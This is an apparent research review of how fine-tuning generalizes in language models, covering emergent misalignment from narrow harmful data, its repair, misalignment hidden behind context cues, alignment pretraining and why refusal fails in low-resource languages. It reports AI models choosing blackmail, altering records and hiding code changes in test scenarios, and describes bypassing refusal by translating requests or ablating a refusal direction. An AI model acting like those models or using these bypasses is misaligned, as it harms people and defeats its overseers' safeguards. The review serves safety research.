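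## Whether beneficial narrow fine-tuning spreads as far as harmful

If harmful fine-tuning spreads through similarities that the model already has, good fine-tuning should spread through them too. Li and colleagues used the distance between prompts to predict where harm would appear, and that distance is the same whether the training answers are good or bad. In the kernel formula for a single score, the kernel between the prompts also stays the same when a good training answer replaces a bad one, and only the training signal reverses.

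However, the training signal can also differ in size. Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05. The signal G is (−0.05, 0.05) when training on the good answer and (0.95, −0.95) when training on the bad one. A small step on the bad answer therefore has 19 times the effect of a step on the good one. The effects are equal in size only if the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each answer.

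Repairing a model that earlier fine-tuning made harmful is an easier test of good data than improving an ordinary model. The harmful model gives many bad answers, so training on good ones gives a large signal. It also behaved well before the harmful fine-tuning.

### Repairing a misaligned model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on good answers. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. The paper gives the number of secure-code examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four examples would be 140.

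The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing the original training. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The repair used far fewer examples than the harmful training, but that doesn't show that good behaviour spreads more easily. The figure of 6,000 was the size of the harmful dataset, not the minimum number of examples needed to cause harm, and the repair started from a model with a large training signal.

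A developer can also try to prevent the damage during harmful fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five methods that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models:

- a penalty on moving the output probabilities away from those of a safe model
- a penalty on changes in the activations
- steering with an evil persona vector during training
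- inoculation
- mixing in general instruction data

Each method was judged by whether it prevented broad misalignment, let the model learn the customer's task, and kept its answers coherent. Mixing in general data worked best overall when the examples were selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model rated their probability.

### Misalignment hidden behind context

A repaired model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for this by adding cues from the training data to the usual open-ended questions. They asked models trained on insecure code to write their answers as Python strings. For models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip.

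| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
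| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the original control for emergent misalignment, users asked for insecure code for a security course. That training looked harmless on the standard questions, but the last row shows that GPT-4.1 became misaligned when a question came with a similar note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3%.

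Mixing good and bad data left far more hidden misalignment than training on bad data and then good data. The kernel formula suggests how mixing can hide harm. In an invented example, a gradient has three entries, for a general harmful trait, the code format and the chat format. Insecure code has the gradient (1, 1, 0), an ordinary chat question has (1, 0, 1), and a chat question with the code cue has (1, 1, 1).

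Suppose training must raise the harm score on insecure code by 3. Training on insecure code alone changes the parameters by (1.5, 1.5, 0), which raises the score by 1.5 on the ordinary question and by 3 on the question with the cue. If the developer adds good chat data that holds the score on the ordinary question at 0, the change becomes (1, 2, −1), and the score on the question with the cue still rises by 2. The contrasting data here ties harm to the code format, whereas in the earlier worked example it separated harm from format and so corrected over-refusal.

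Inoculation can also leave hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, even harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, led to misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In a separate test with false answers to trivia questions, hidden misalignment was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself. When the training instruction was repeated, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's.

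These results suggest that the effects of good data also weaken as prompts become less similar to the training data. Fine-tuning on good chat data removed nearly all the misalignment in ordinary chat, but less of it in responses to prompts that looked like code. A developer who tests a repair only on ordinary questions will therefore overestimate how well it works on other prompts.

### Improving a model that nobody has damaged

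*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) is the closest test of the opposite of emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter helpful-only model on examples that followed a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. In the narrow version, they removed whole categories of safety problem from the training examples, and the model still became significantly safer on those categories.

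The model started without safety training, so it had much room to improve. The significance tests treated the five answers to each prompt as independent trials, which probably overstates the certainty, since a model tends to answer the same prompt in similar ways. The ranking of the ethical perspectives written into the constitution could also change as the tests became less like the training data.

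OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o improved less clearly. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, and fine-tuning on good synthetic answers either lowered the score or left it about the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data sometimes raised the score, up to three times the original level, mainly because the model gave the same kinds of bad answers as before, but more often.

Anthropic has reported larger gains from good data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from committing harmful acts, such as blackmail, as an agent in fictional scenarios. These tests, called honeypots, offer the model an unethical way to achieve its goal. Before the training, it chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

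They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave in very similar scenarios. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the decision lowered it to about 3%. A larger set of these transcripts, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

A dataset of only 3 million tokens did equally well. In it, the assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas, so the assistant itself neither acts nor faces the temptation. The resulting model also did better than the honeypot-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour.

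The quality of the answers was crucial. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. The training prompts were presumably about as far from the honeypots with or without the rewriting, so a measure based on prompts alone would not detect this difference, though the gradient kernel for full answers might.

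This differs from training on bad medical advice because the data, though small, wasn't narrow. The dilemmas came from many sections of the constitution, and the answers stated general principles. Anthropic also ran all the tests on its own models, after trying many versions of the training data.

Beneficial fine-tuning can also generalize poorly when its target is too narrow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

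The agents improved each method using three to five benchmarks for one failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains mostly carried over to Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. But when the agents improved a method using only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. The search itself may partly explain this, because picking the best of many attempts on one test favours methods that exploit that test's quirks.

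Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts at the data and chose among them using the same kind of audit, which covered all ten failures. The result shows that a small dataset can correct known failures, but not that the improvement extends to untargeted ones. Chen and colleagues note that correcting one failure can worsen another, which would be unexpected if the training strengthened a single good trait.

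### Good and bad text in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared good and bad data under more closely matched conditions. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion of higher-quality text. For one model, they added documents about AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for another, documents about AI systems behaving well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. For a third model, they removed most text about AI using a list of blocked terms.

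They then gave the models questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 good or bad documents per question. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
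| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Here, the effects of good data spread much further than those of bad data. Training on ordinary web text left the rate close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had room to rise or fall. The bad documents raised it by six percentage points on covered questions and didn't raise it on uncovered ones, while the good documents lowered it by more than 30 points on both.

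Each condition had only one training run, and choosing between two options is much simpler than acting as an agent. The questions that training didn't cover were also about similar risks, so they don't test how far the effect spreads beyond AI safety.

The benefit lasted through later fine-tuning on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good documents chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Average scores on general ability tests were two to four points lower. After the same fine-tuning, the model pretrained on bad documents also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so bad examples in pretraining don't necessarily make the final model worse.

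But when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data, the good documents did not protect them from emergent misalignment. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested adding alignment text late in pretraining to models of 10 to 100 billion parameters. The text helped when later fine-tuning fully specified the intended behaviour, but it did not reliably compensate for fine-tuning data that was ambiguous or left out important situations.

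### Good chemistry answers that cause misalignment

The clearest evidence that beneficial narrow fine-tuning doesn't spread as far as harmful fine-tuning comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The researchers took chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and paired them with the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted answers in another. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

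The upvoted answers were popular with chemists but didn't demonstrate honesty or concern for others, so they are a weak test of good behaviour and closer to a neutral control. If they are treated as a control, the extra harm from the downvoted answers is the effect of answer quality, and the harm common to both datasets has another cause.

In OpenAI's experiments with human-written data, GPT-4o began to give slightly incoherent answers after 5 to 10 steps of training on ordinary human answers, and the judge rated some of them as misaligned. When the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models either. Having GPT-4o make small changes to the human answers before training reduced both incoherence and misalignment, so the answers' unfamiliar style was probably part of the problem.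 The chemistry answers may have had the same effect, although the chemistry study used a different model and told its judge to score harm separately from coherence.

### What could explain an asymmetry

Limited room for improvement explains some of the difference between the effects of good and bad data. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, and fine-tuning shifts the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 2 in either direction. Bad data raises the rate to about 13%, while good data lowers it to about 0.3%. Although the log-odds shift by the same amount, only the increase is easy to detect. The clearest improvements came from models with room to improve, such as the helpful-only model and Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. But room to improve isn't enough, since the first 10,000 examples of good behaviour helped Sonnet 4 only a little.

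Forgetting of earlier safety training would explain why even harmless data can weaken refusal and why the upvoted chemistry answers did damage. But helpful-only GPT-4o had no safety training to forget and still became misaligned. The repair with health advice also counts against complete forgetting, because about 140 correct answers could hardly have retaught GPT-4o its broad good behaviour. Most of that behaviour was probably still available.

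The timing of the damage is less informative, because either gradual forgetting or a harmful trait that grows stronger with further training could produce the late onset of misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein observed.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning returns the model to behaviour from pretraining, where harmful AI characters may be more common than good ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to that character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of features that control misalignment in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

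Such stories may be where harmful traits come from, but this doesn't show that pretraining makes good traits harder to strengthen. Good documents had a large effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, which suggests that it doesn't, at least for training on documents. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found that the harmlessness of a pretrained model's answers to particular questions had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the harmlessness of the misaligned model's answers. If misalignment were simply a return to pretrained behaviour, the correlation should be stronger.

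The tests can also create an asymmetry between harmful and beneficial fine-tuning. OpenAI's main score counts malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a model that already scores 0% can't improve its score by becoming more honest or considerate. Domingues and colleagues point out that standard safety benchmarks measure a model's safety at one point in time rather than the change that fine-tuning caused, so the results mix the effect of fine-tuning with behaviour the model already had.

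Conversely, a test that covers only known failures can make beneficial training look broader than it is. After substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested models in other simulated workplaces and found frontier models altering records and hiding a code change.

An experiment to separate these explanations could start with a model that has no safety training and gives good and bad answers about equally often. Researchers would fine-tune copies of it on good, bad or neutral answers to the same narrow set of questions. The model would write all the answers itself, and the researchers would match them for style and initial probability. They would then measure how far each copy's log-odds of giving good answers to unrelated questions moved. The log-odds can move equally far in both directions, so neither limited room for improvement nor a one-sided test could create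 an asymmetry.

If bad answers still had a larger effect than good ones, the pretrained prior would be the most likely cause, and adding good or bad documents to pretraining should change the size of the gap. Repeating the experiment on a safety-trained copy of the model would test whether fine-tuning makes it forget its safety training. If so, neutral answers should make that copy behave worse but barely change the original.

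## Safety training in one language tested in others

Translating a request changes nearly all its tokens but keeps its meaning almost the same. Languages also differ in how much pretraining text they have. If the effects of fine-tuning spread through similarities learned in pretraining, a model trained to refuse in English should refuse most reliably in languages whose sentences it already represents much like English ones.

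Tests that use translated requests are imperfect. Translation can soften a request's harmful intent, and a model that writes a language poorly may give an answer that neither refuses nor helps. The safety training of released chat models may also have included several languages, so a refusal in German is weak evidence that the effects of English training spread to German.

### Refusal rates by language

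In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach gave GPT-4 harmful requests translated from English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, report that these requests succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little text in models' training data, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely to lead to harmful content.

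The models have changed since then, but the gap remains. In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues published a review of 50 studies, most of which attribute the gap to uneven pretraining. One study found that safety training mainly helps in languages that pretraining covered well. Another found that teaching a safety-trained model a new language can weaken refusal, even if the new data is harmless. The review also found few safety benchmarks for African languages. Many multilingual benchmarks are translated from English and can miss harms specific to a culture.

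In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three open models on 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier to detect refusals. The table gives the share of requests each model did not refuse in seven of the languages.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
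|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba stands out in all three models. But the amount of pretraining text can't explain the whole pattern, because Japanese had higher rates than Thai despite having far more text online.

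An answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. Llama 3.1 8B understood few of the Yoruba requests in the test by Anyanwu and colleagues, so much of the 82.9% in the table may consist of confused answers.

Faruna (2026) reports in *LSR* that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. This is weak evidence about the effect of language alone, because there were only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were direct while the others presented the same harm as history, folklore or fiction. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by English keywords, which could miss a refusal written in Hausa. Anyanwu and colleagues, who used openly harmful requests in every language, found a smaller gap between English and Yoruba for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash.

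### English training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

To test the similarity claim directly, researchers need to control the language of the training data and measure similarity in a pretrained model. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) did both in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, though they trained models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and threats, rather than to refuse requests.

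They used DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then sampled 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages. The table gives the average share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

| Model | Before training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
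| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less than the two smaller ones, probably because Li and colleagues used a form of LoRA to train less than 2% of the larger models' parameters but trained all the parameters of the smaller ones. The training also made the continuations less fluent.

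To find out why some languages improved more than others, they took 200 toxic prompts in each language and measured how often mGPT's representation of a prompt was closest to that of its English translation, averaged across all layers. Across languages, this matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half the variation. Spanish, Dutch, German and other languages related to English had the highest accuracy and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions. The results for Llama 2 and BLOOM 7.1B were similar.

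The similarity claim predicts this result, and mGPT had no chat or safety training that could have created the similarities. But the evidence is a correlation across a few languages. The four languages that improved least also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the model may differ on them in other ways, such as how well it writes.

Li and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. A neuron in a transformer's MLP layers responds when the incoming activation has a large inner product with one vector, and it adds a multiple of a second vector to the layer's output. Of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, the researchers found 36 that were active on toxic English prompts and promoted toxic words. Some of these promoted words with related meanings in several languages. Suppressing all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English training,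 the same neurons were less active in every language.

These neurons illustrate both factors in the gradient kernel. Toxic prompts in different languages activate the same neurons, which suggests that the prompts have similar activations. The neurons also promote toxic words in several languages, so the backward signals are probably similar too.

Refusal may not transfer between languages as easily as reduced toxicity. A model can become less toxic by making certain words less likely on every prompt, without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. To refuse appropriately, it has to recognize a harmful purpose, even when the request contains no offensive words, and then respond in a way it rarely responds to ordinary requests in that language. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which refusal training transferred poorly between languages. Their own result doesn't cover low-resource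 languages, where refusal fails most often, because their toxicity classifier didn't support those languages.

### A refusal direction that works across languages

Research on refusal has mostly examined models already trained to refuse. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), ablating one direction from a chat model's activations largely disables refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested whether a direction taken from one language has the same effects in others.

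They computed each direction in the same way as Aziz and colleagues, but used only harmful requests that the model tended to refuse. They tried several layers and token positions and kept the direction whose ablation reduced refusal most. Ablating the English direction made the models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, typically raising the share of requests the models didn't refuse to around 90% or more. In Yoruba, ablating the English direction in Gemma 2 raised this share from 57% to 87%, while adding the direction instead lowered the share to 28%.

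These models therefore seem to use much the same direction to refuse, regardless of language. The result is only weak evidence about pretraining, because safety training could have created the shared direction, especially if it included several languages.

A shared direction also doesn't explain why refusal fails in some languages. Wang and colleagues propose that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba.

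These scores fit the explanation poorly, because Llama failed to refuse only 3.5% of the German requests but 82.9% of the Yoruba ones. The researchers suggest that Yoruba scored well because its harmful requests formed a compact group, even though they were not well separated from the harmless ones.

The activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests they refused. Wang and colleagues got better evidence by changing the activations directly. They subtracted the average activation for refused harmful requests from the average for answered ones. When they added this difference to the activations for refused requests, the models answered 20% to 70% of them. When they subtracted it from the activations for answered requests, the models refused nearly all of them. Many failures therefore seem to happen because a request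 doesn't move the activation far enough towards refusal.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (October 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after Ivanova ablated a direction taken from each language.

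| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction removed nearly all refusal in every language, and the Belarusian direction was almost as effective. To compare languages with different starting rates, Ivanova divided each increase by the largest possible increase. For Bashkir requests, the English direction raised the rate by 9.8 percentage points out of a possible 12.1, a score of 0.81. The Belarusian direction scored only 0.13 on the same requests.

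Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Ablating the Tajik direction raised the rate from 25% to 72% for Belarusian requests and from 5% to 33% for English ones. It had no effect on Tajik requests, but the model already refused so few of those that ablation could have changed little.

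The weak Bashkir and Tajik directions may partly reflect how Ivanova obtained them. If a model rarely refuses in a language, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests contains little information about refusal, so a weak direction would not show that the model lacks a usable one in that language. Adding the English direction reduced the share of requests the model did not refuse from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

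The angle between two directions only partly predicted their effects. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly perpendicular to it. But the Tajik direction still affected refusal in English, and the English direction affected refusal in both Tajik and Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25, so comparing them only at layer 30 would understate how much the languages have in common.

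In this model, the separation between harmful and harmless requests roughly tracked refusal. The silhouette score was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. But all the results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the translations, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

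### Failures of language and of cultural content

A request can be unfamiliar because of its language or its cultural references. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two causes in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected literal translations of harmful English requests, then rewrote them with local expressions and settings while keeping the harmful intent.

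For each language, they subtracted the average activation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones. If r is this difference in English and r′ is the difference in another language, the share of the English difference that the other language retains is

(r′ · r) / (r · r)

This share is 100% if the two differences are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if r′ points partly the opposite way. It depends on length as well as angle. In Llama, the Swahili and English differences had a cosine similarity of 0.46, but the Swahili one was about 59% as long, so its share was 27%. The table gives the shares at layer 16, first for literal translations and then for localized versions.

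| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1%, 1.9% | −0.6%, −2.9% | −7.4%, −7.7% | 3.7%, 2.4% |
| Llama | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | 5.8%, 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2%, 0.5% | 1.0%, −2.2% | −1.1%, −2.3% | 8.6%, 6.6% |

Every share was below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. Rewriting the requests for the local culture changed the shares by at most about three percentage points, so most of the loss had already occurred with literal translation. The literal and localized differences had cosine similarities above 0.95, though these are somewhat inflated because both differences use the same average for harmless requests.

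A model with a small retained share may still recognize harm, because a shift only 5% as large as the English one could separate harmful from harmless requests if it were consistent. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues derived from ten languages separated them even in Yoruba. Oppong and colleagues derived their direction only from English. The figures above also come from a single layer, and Ivanova's results suggest that relying on one layer can be misleading.

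The geometry also failed to predict refusal. Oppong and colleagues measured how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase in English or the target language. On literal translations, the average probability was 3.6% for Hausa and about 0.2% for each of the other three languages, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English difference. The measure misses refusals with unusual wording, so these values probably understate how often the models refuse.

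Native speakers who read the answers found that some failures were due to weak language ability. Models repeated Amharic requests or produced corrupted script, and one inserted Bible verses into answers in Twi. Other failures occurred even when the model could write the language well. Mistral, for example, answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

### Training the parts that languages share

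Refusal training in English can affect a model's behavior in another language only if the two languages' gradients overlap. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (August 2026) looked for this overlap and used it to choose which parameters to train.

They first identified neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in adjacent layers if they were active together or if changing one affected the other. They called the linked neurons a safety pathway and compared the English pathway with those for nine other languages.

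To test the neurons that each language shared with English, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average value on harmless requests. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B and from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. Doing the same to random pathways of equal size changed the rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Refusal in the other languages therefore depends partly on neurons that also support refusal in English.

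Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parameters of the English pathway, less than 1% of each model, on harmful requests paired with safe answers in English and other languages. In Llama, the attack success rate on AdvBench-x fell from 40% to 2% in Bengali and from 49% to 1% in Swahili.

They explain the transfer with a first-order formula. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss in English and g′ the gradient in another language, both restricted to the shared parameters. If the training data in the other language has weight α, one step changes the safety loss in that language by about

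−η × (g′ · g + α × g′ · g′)

where η is the step size. The first term is the gradient kernel between the languages, and the second is the effect of training on the other language directly. With gradients g = (1, 0) and g′ = (0.2, 1), English training alone lowers the other language's loss by 0.2η. Adding data in that language at equal weight lowers it by 1.24η. Even a small amount of translated data can therefore help a lot when the languages have little overlap.

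Miao and colleagues also trained on English data alone, which is the more direct test of how refusal training spreads to other languages. The table gives attack success rates averaged across languages on AdvBench-x and MultiJail, another multilingual set of harmful requests.

| Model and test | Before training | English data only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
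| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Training on English data alone produced most of the improvement in Gemma. Qwen3's starting rates are uncertain. Another comparison in the study gives 14% on AdvBench-x and 28% on MultiJail, so the researchers may have swapped the two columns. Either way, Qwen3's rate on MultiJail was 23% after training on English alone, compared with 8% after training on other languages as well.

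Training on several languages also helped with a language left out of the training. The researchers repeated the training on Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and then testing the model on it. The average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali still had the highest rate, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%. However, the study's main comparison gives Gemma's starting rate for Bengali as 20.3%, so small differences between the study's figures may not be meaningful.

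The choice of parameters mattered more in Qwen3 than in Llama. Training random pathways of the same size lowered Llama's rate on AdvBench-x from 20.9% to 1.6%, close to the 0.9% for the selected pathway, so most of that drop must have come from the data. In Qwen3, the rate on MultiJail was 26.9% with random pathways and 8.3% with the selected one.

A model could also score well on these tests by refusing too much. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On multilingual exam questions, the refusal rate stayed below 0.6% in all three models. XSTest is in English and exam questions rarely look harmful, so neither test shows whether the models now refuse harmless requests that look harmful in Bengali or Swahili.

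### Three explanations for the failures

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in another language because it doesn't understand the request or doesn't represent it as harmful, or because its representation of harm doesn't lead to refusal.

Poor understanding plausibly explains Llama 3.1 8B's results in Yoruba and the corrupted answers in Amharic. It would also limit the danger, since a model that doesn't understand a request can rarely give useful help with it. But it can't explain Mistral's coherent answer in Swahili, and it probably doesn't explain why Llama answered a quarter of the harmful requests in Japanese.

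The fine-tuning by Miao and colleagues is further evidence against poor understanding as a general cause. Brief training on translated refusals could hardly have taught Llama Bengali or Swahili. The model also still answered nearly all the multilingual exam questions, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything outside English. It must already have represented enough of the requests' meaning to learn when to refuse.

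A weak representation of harm would explain why harmful and harmless requests overlap more in Bashkir and Tajik, and why most African languages retained so little of the difference seen in English. The main evidence against this explanation is that Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in low-resource languages, often in requests that the models answered. Their finding better fits a weak link between the representation of harm and refusal. If safety training in English mainly strengthened the link between the English representation of harm and refusal, a weaker or slightly different representation in another language might not trigger refusal.

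Adding the English refusal direction roughly halved the share of unrefused requests in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, so the last step, from the refusal direction to an actual refusal, still works at least partly in the worst-affected languages. The failure must therefore lie largely before that step. These experiments can't show whether the model represents harm weakly or links it weakly to refusal, because adding the direction bypasses both steps. The direction also mixes harm with refusal, since researchers obtain it by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring harm and refusal separately on the same requests.

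## Recognizing harm without refusing

Safety training carries over to a new input only if the model represents the input as harmful and that representation leads to a refusal. If either step fails, the model answers the request, and you can't tell from the response which one failed. In an invented example, a model refuses when its harm signal times the strength of the link from that signal to refusal exceeds 1. An English request with a signal of 0.9 and a link strength of 2 reaches 1.8, so the model refuses. A Yoruba request with a signal of 0.4 and the same link strength reaches only 0.8, and an encoded request with a signal of 0.9 and a link strength of 1 reaches 0.9, so the model answers both.

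*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that these failures need opposite remedies but can't be distinguished by refusal rates. A weak signal calls for more or better safety data, while a weak link needs repair. The researchers tried to separate the two with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, but withdrew the result.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

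Chat models place each request inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token after it. The model has access to the whole request at both positions. They first tested how omitting the template tokens after the request affects refusal of openly harmful requests.

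| Model | Refusal rate with the tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

Refusal therefore depends partly on those tokens. But a prompt without them also differs from the models' fine-tuning data, so the drop alone doesn't show where refusal forms.

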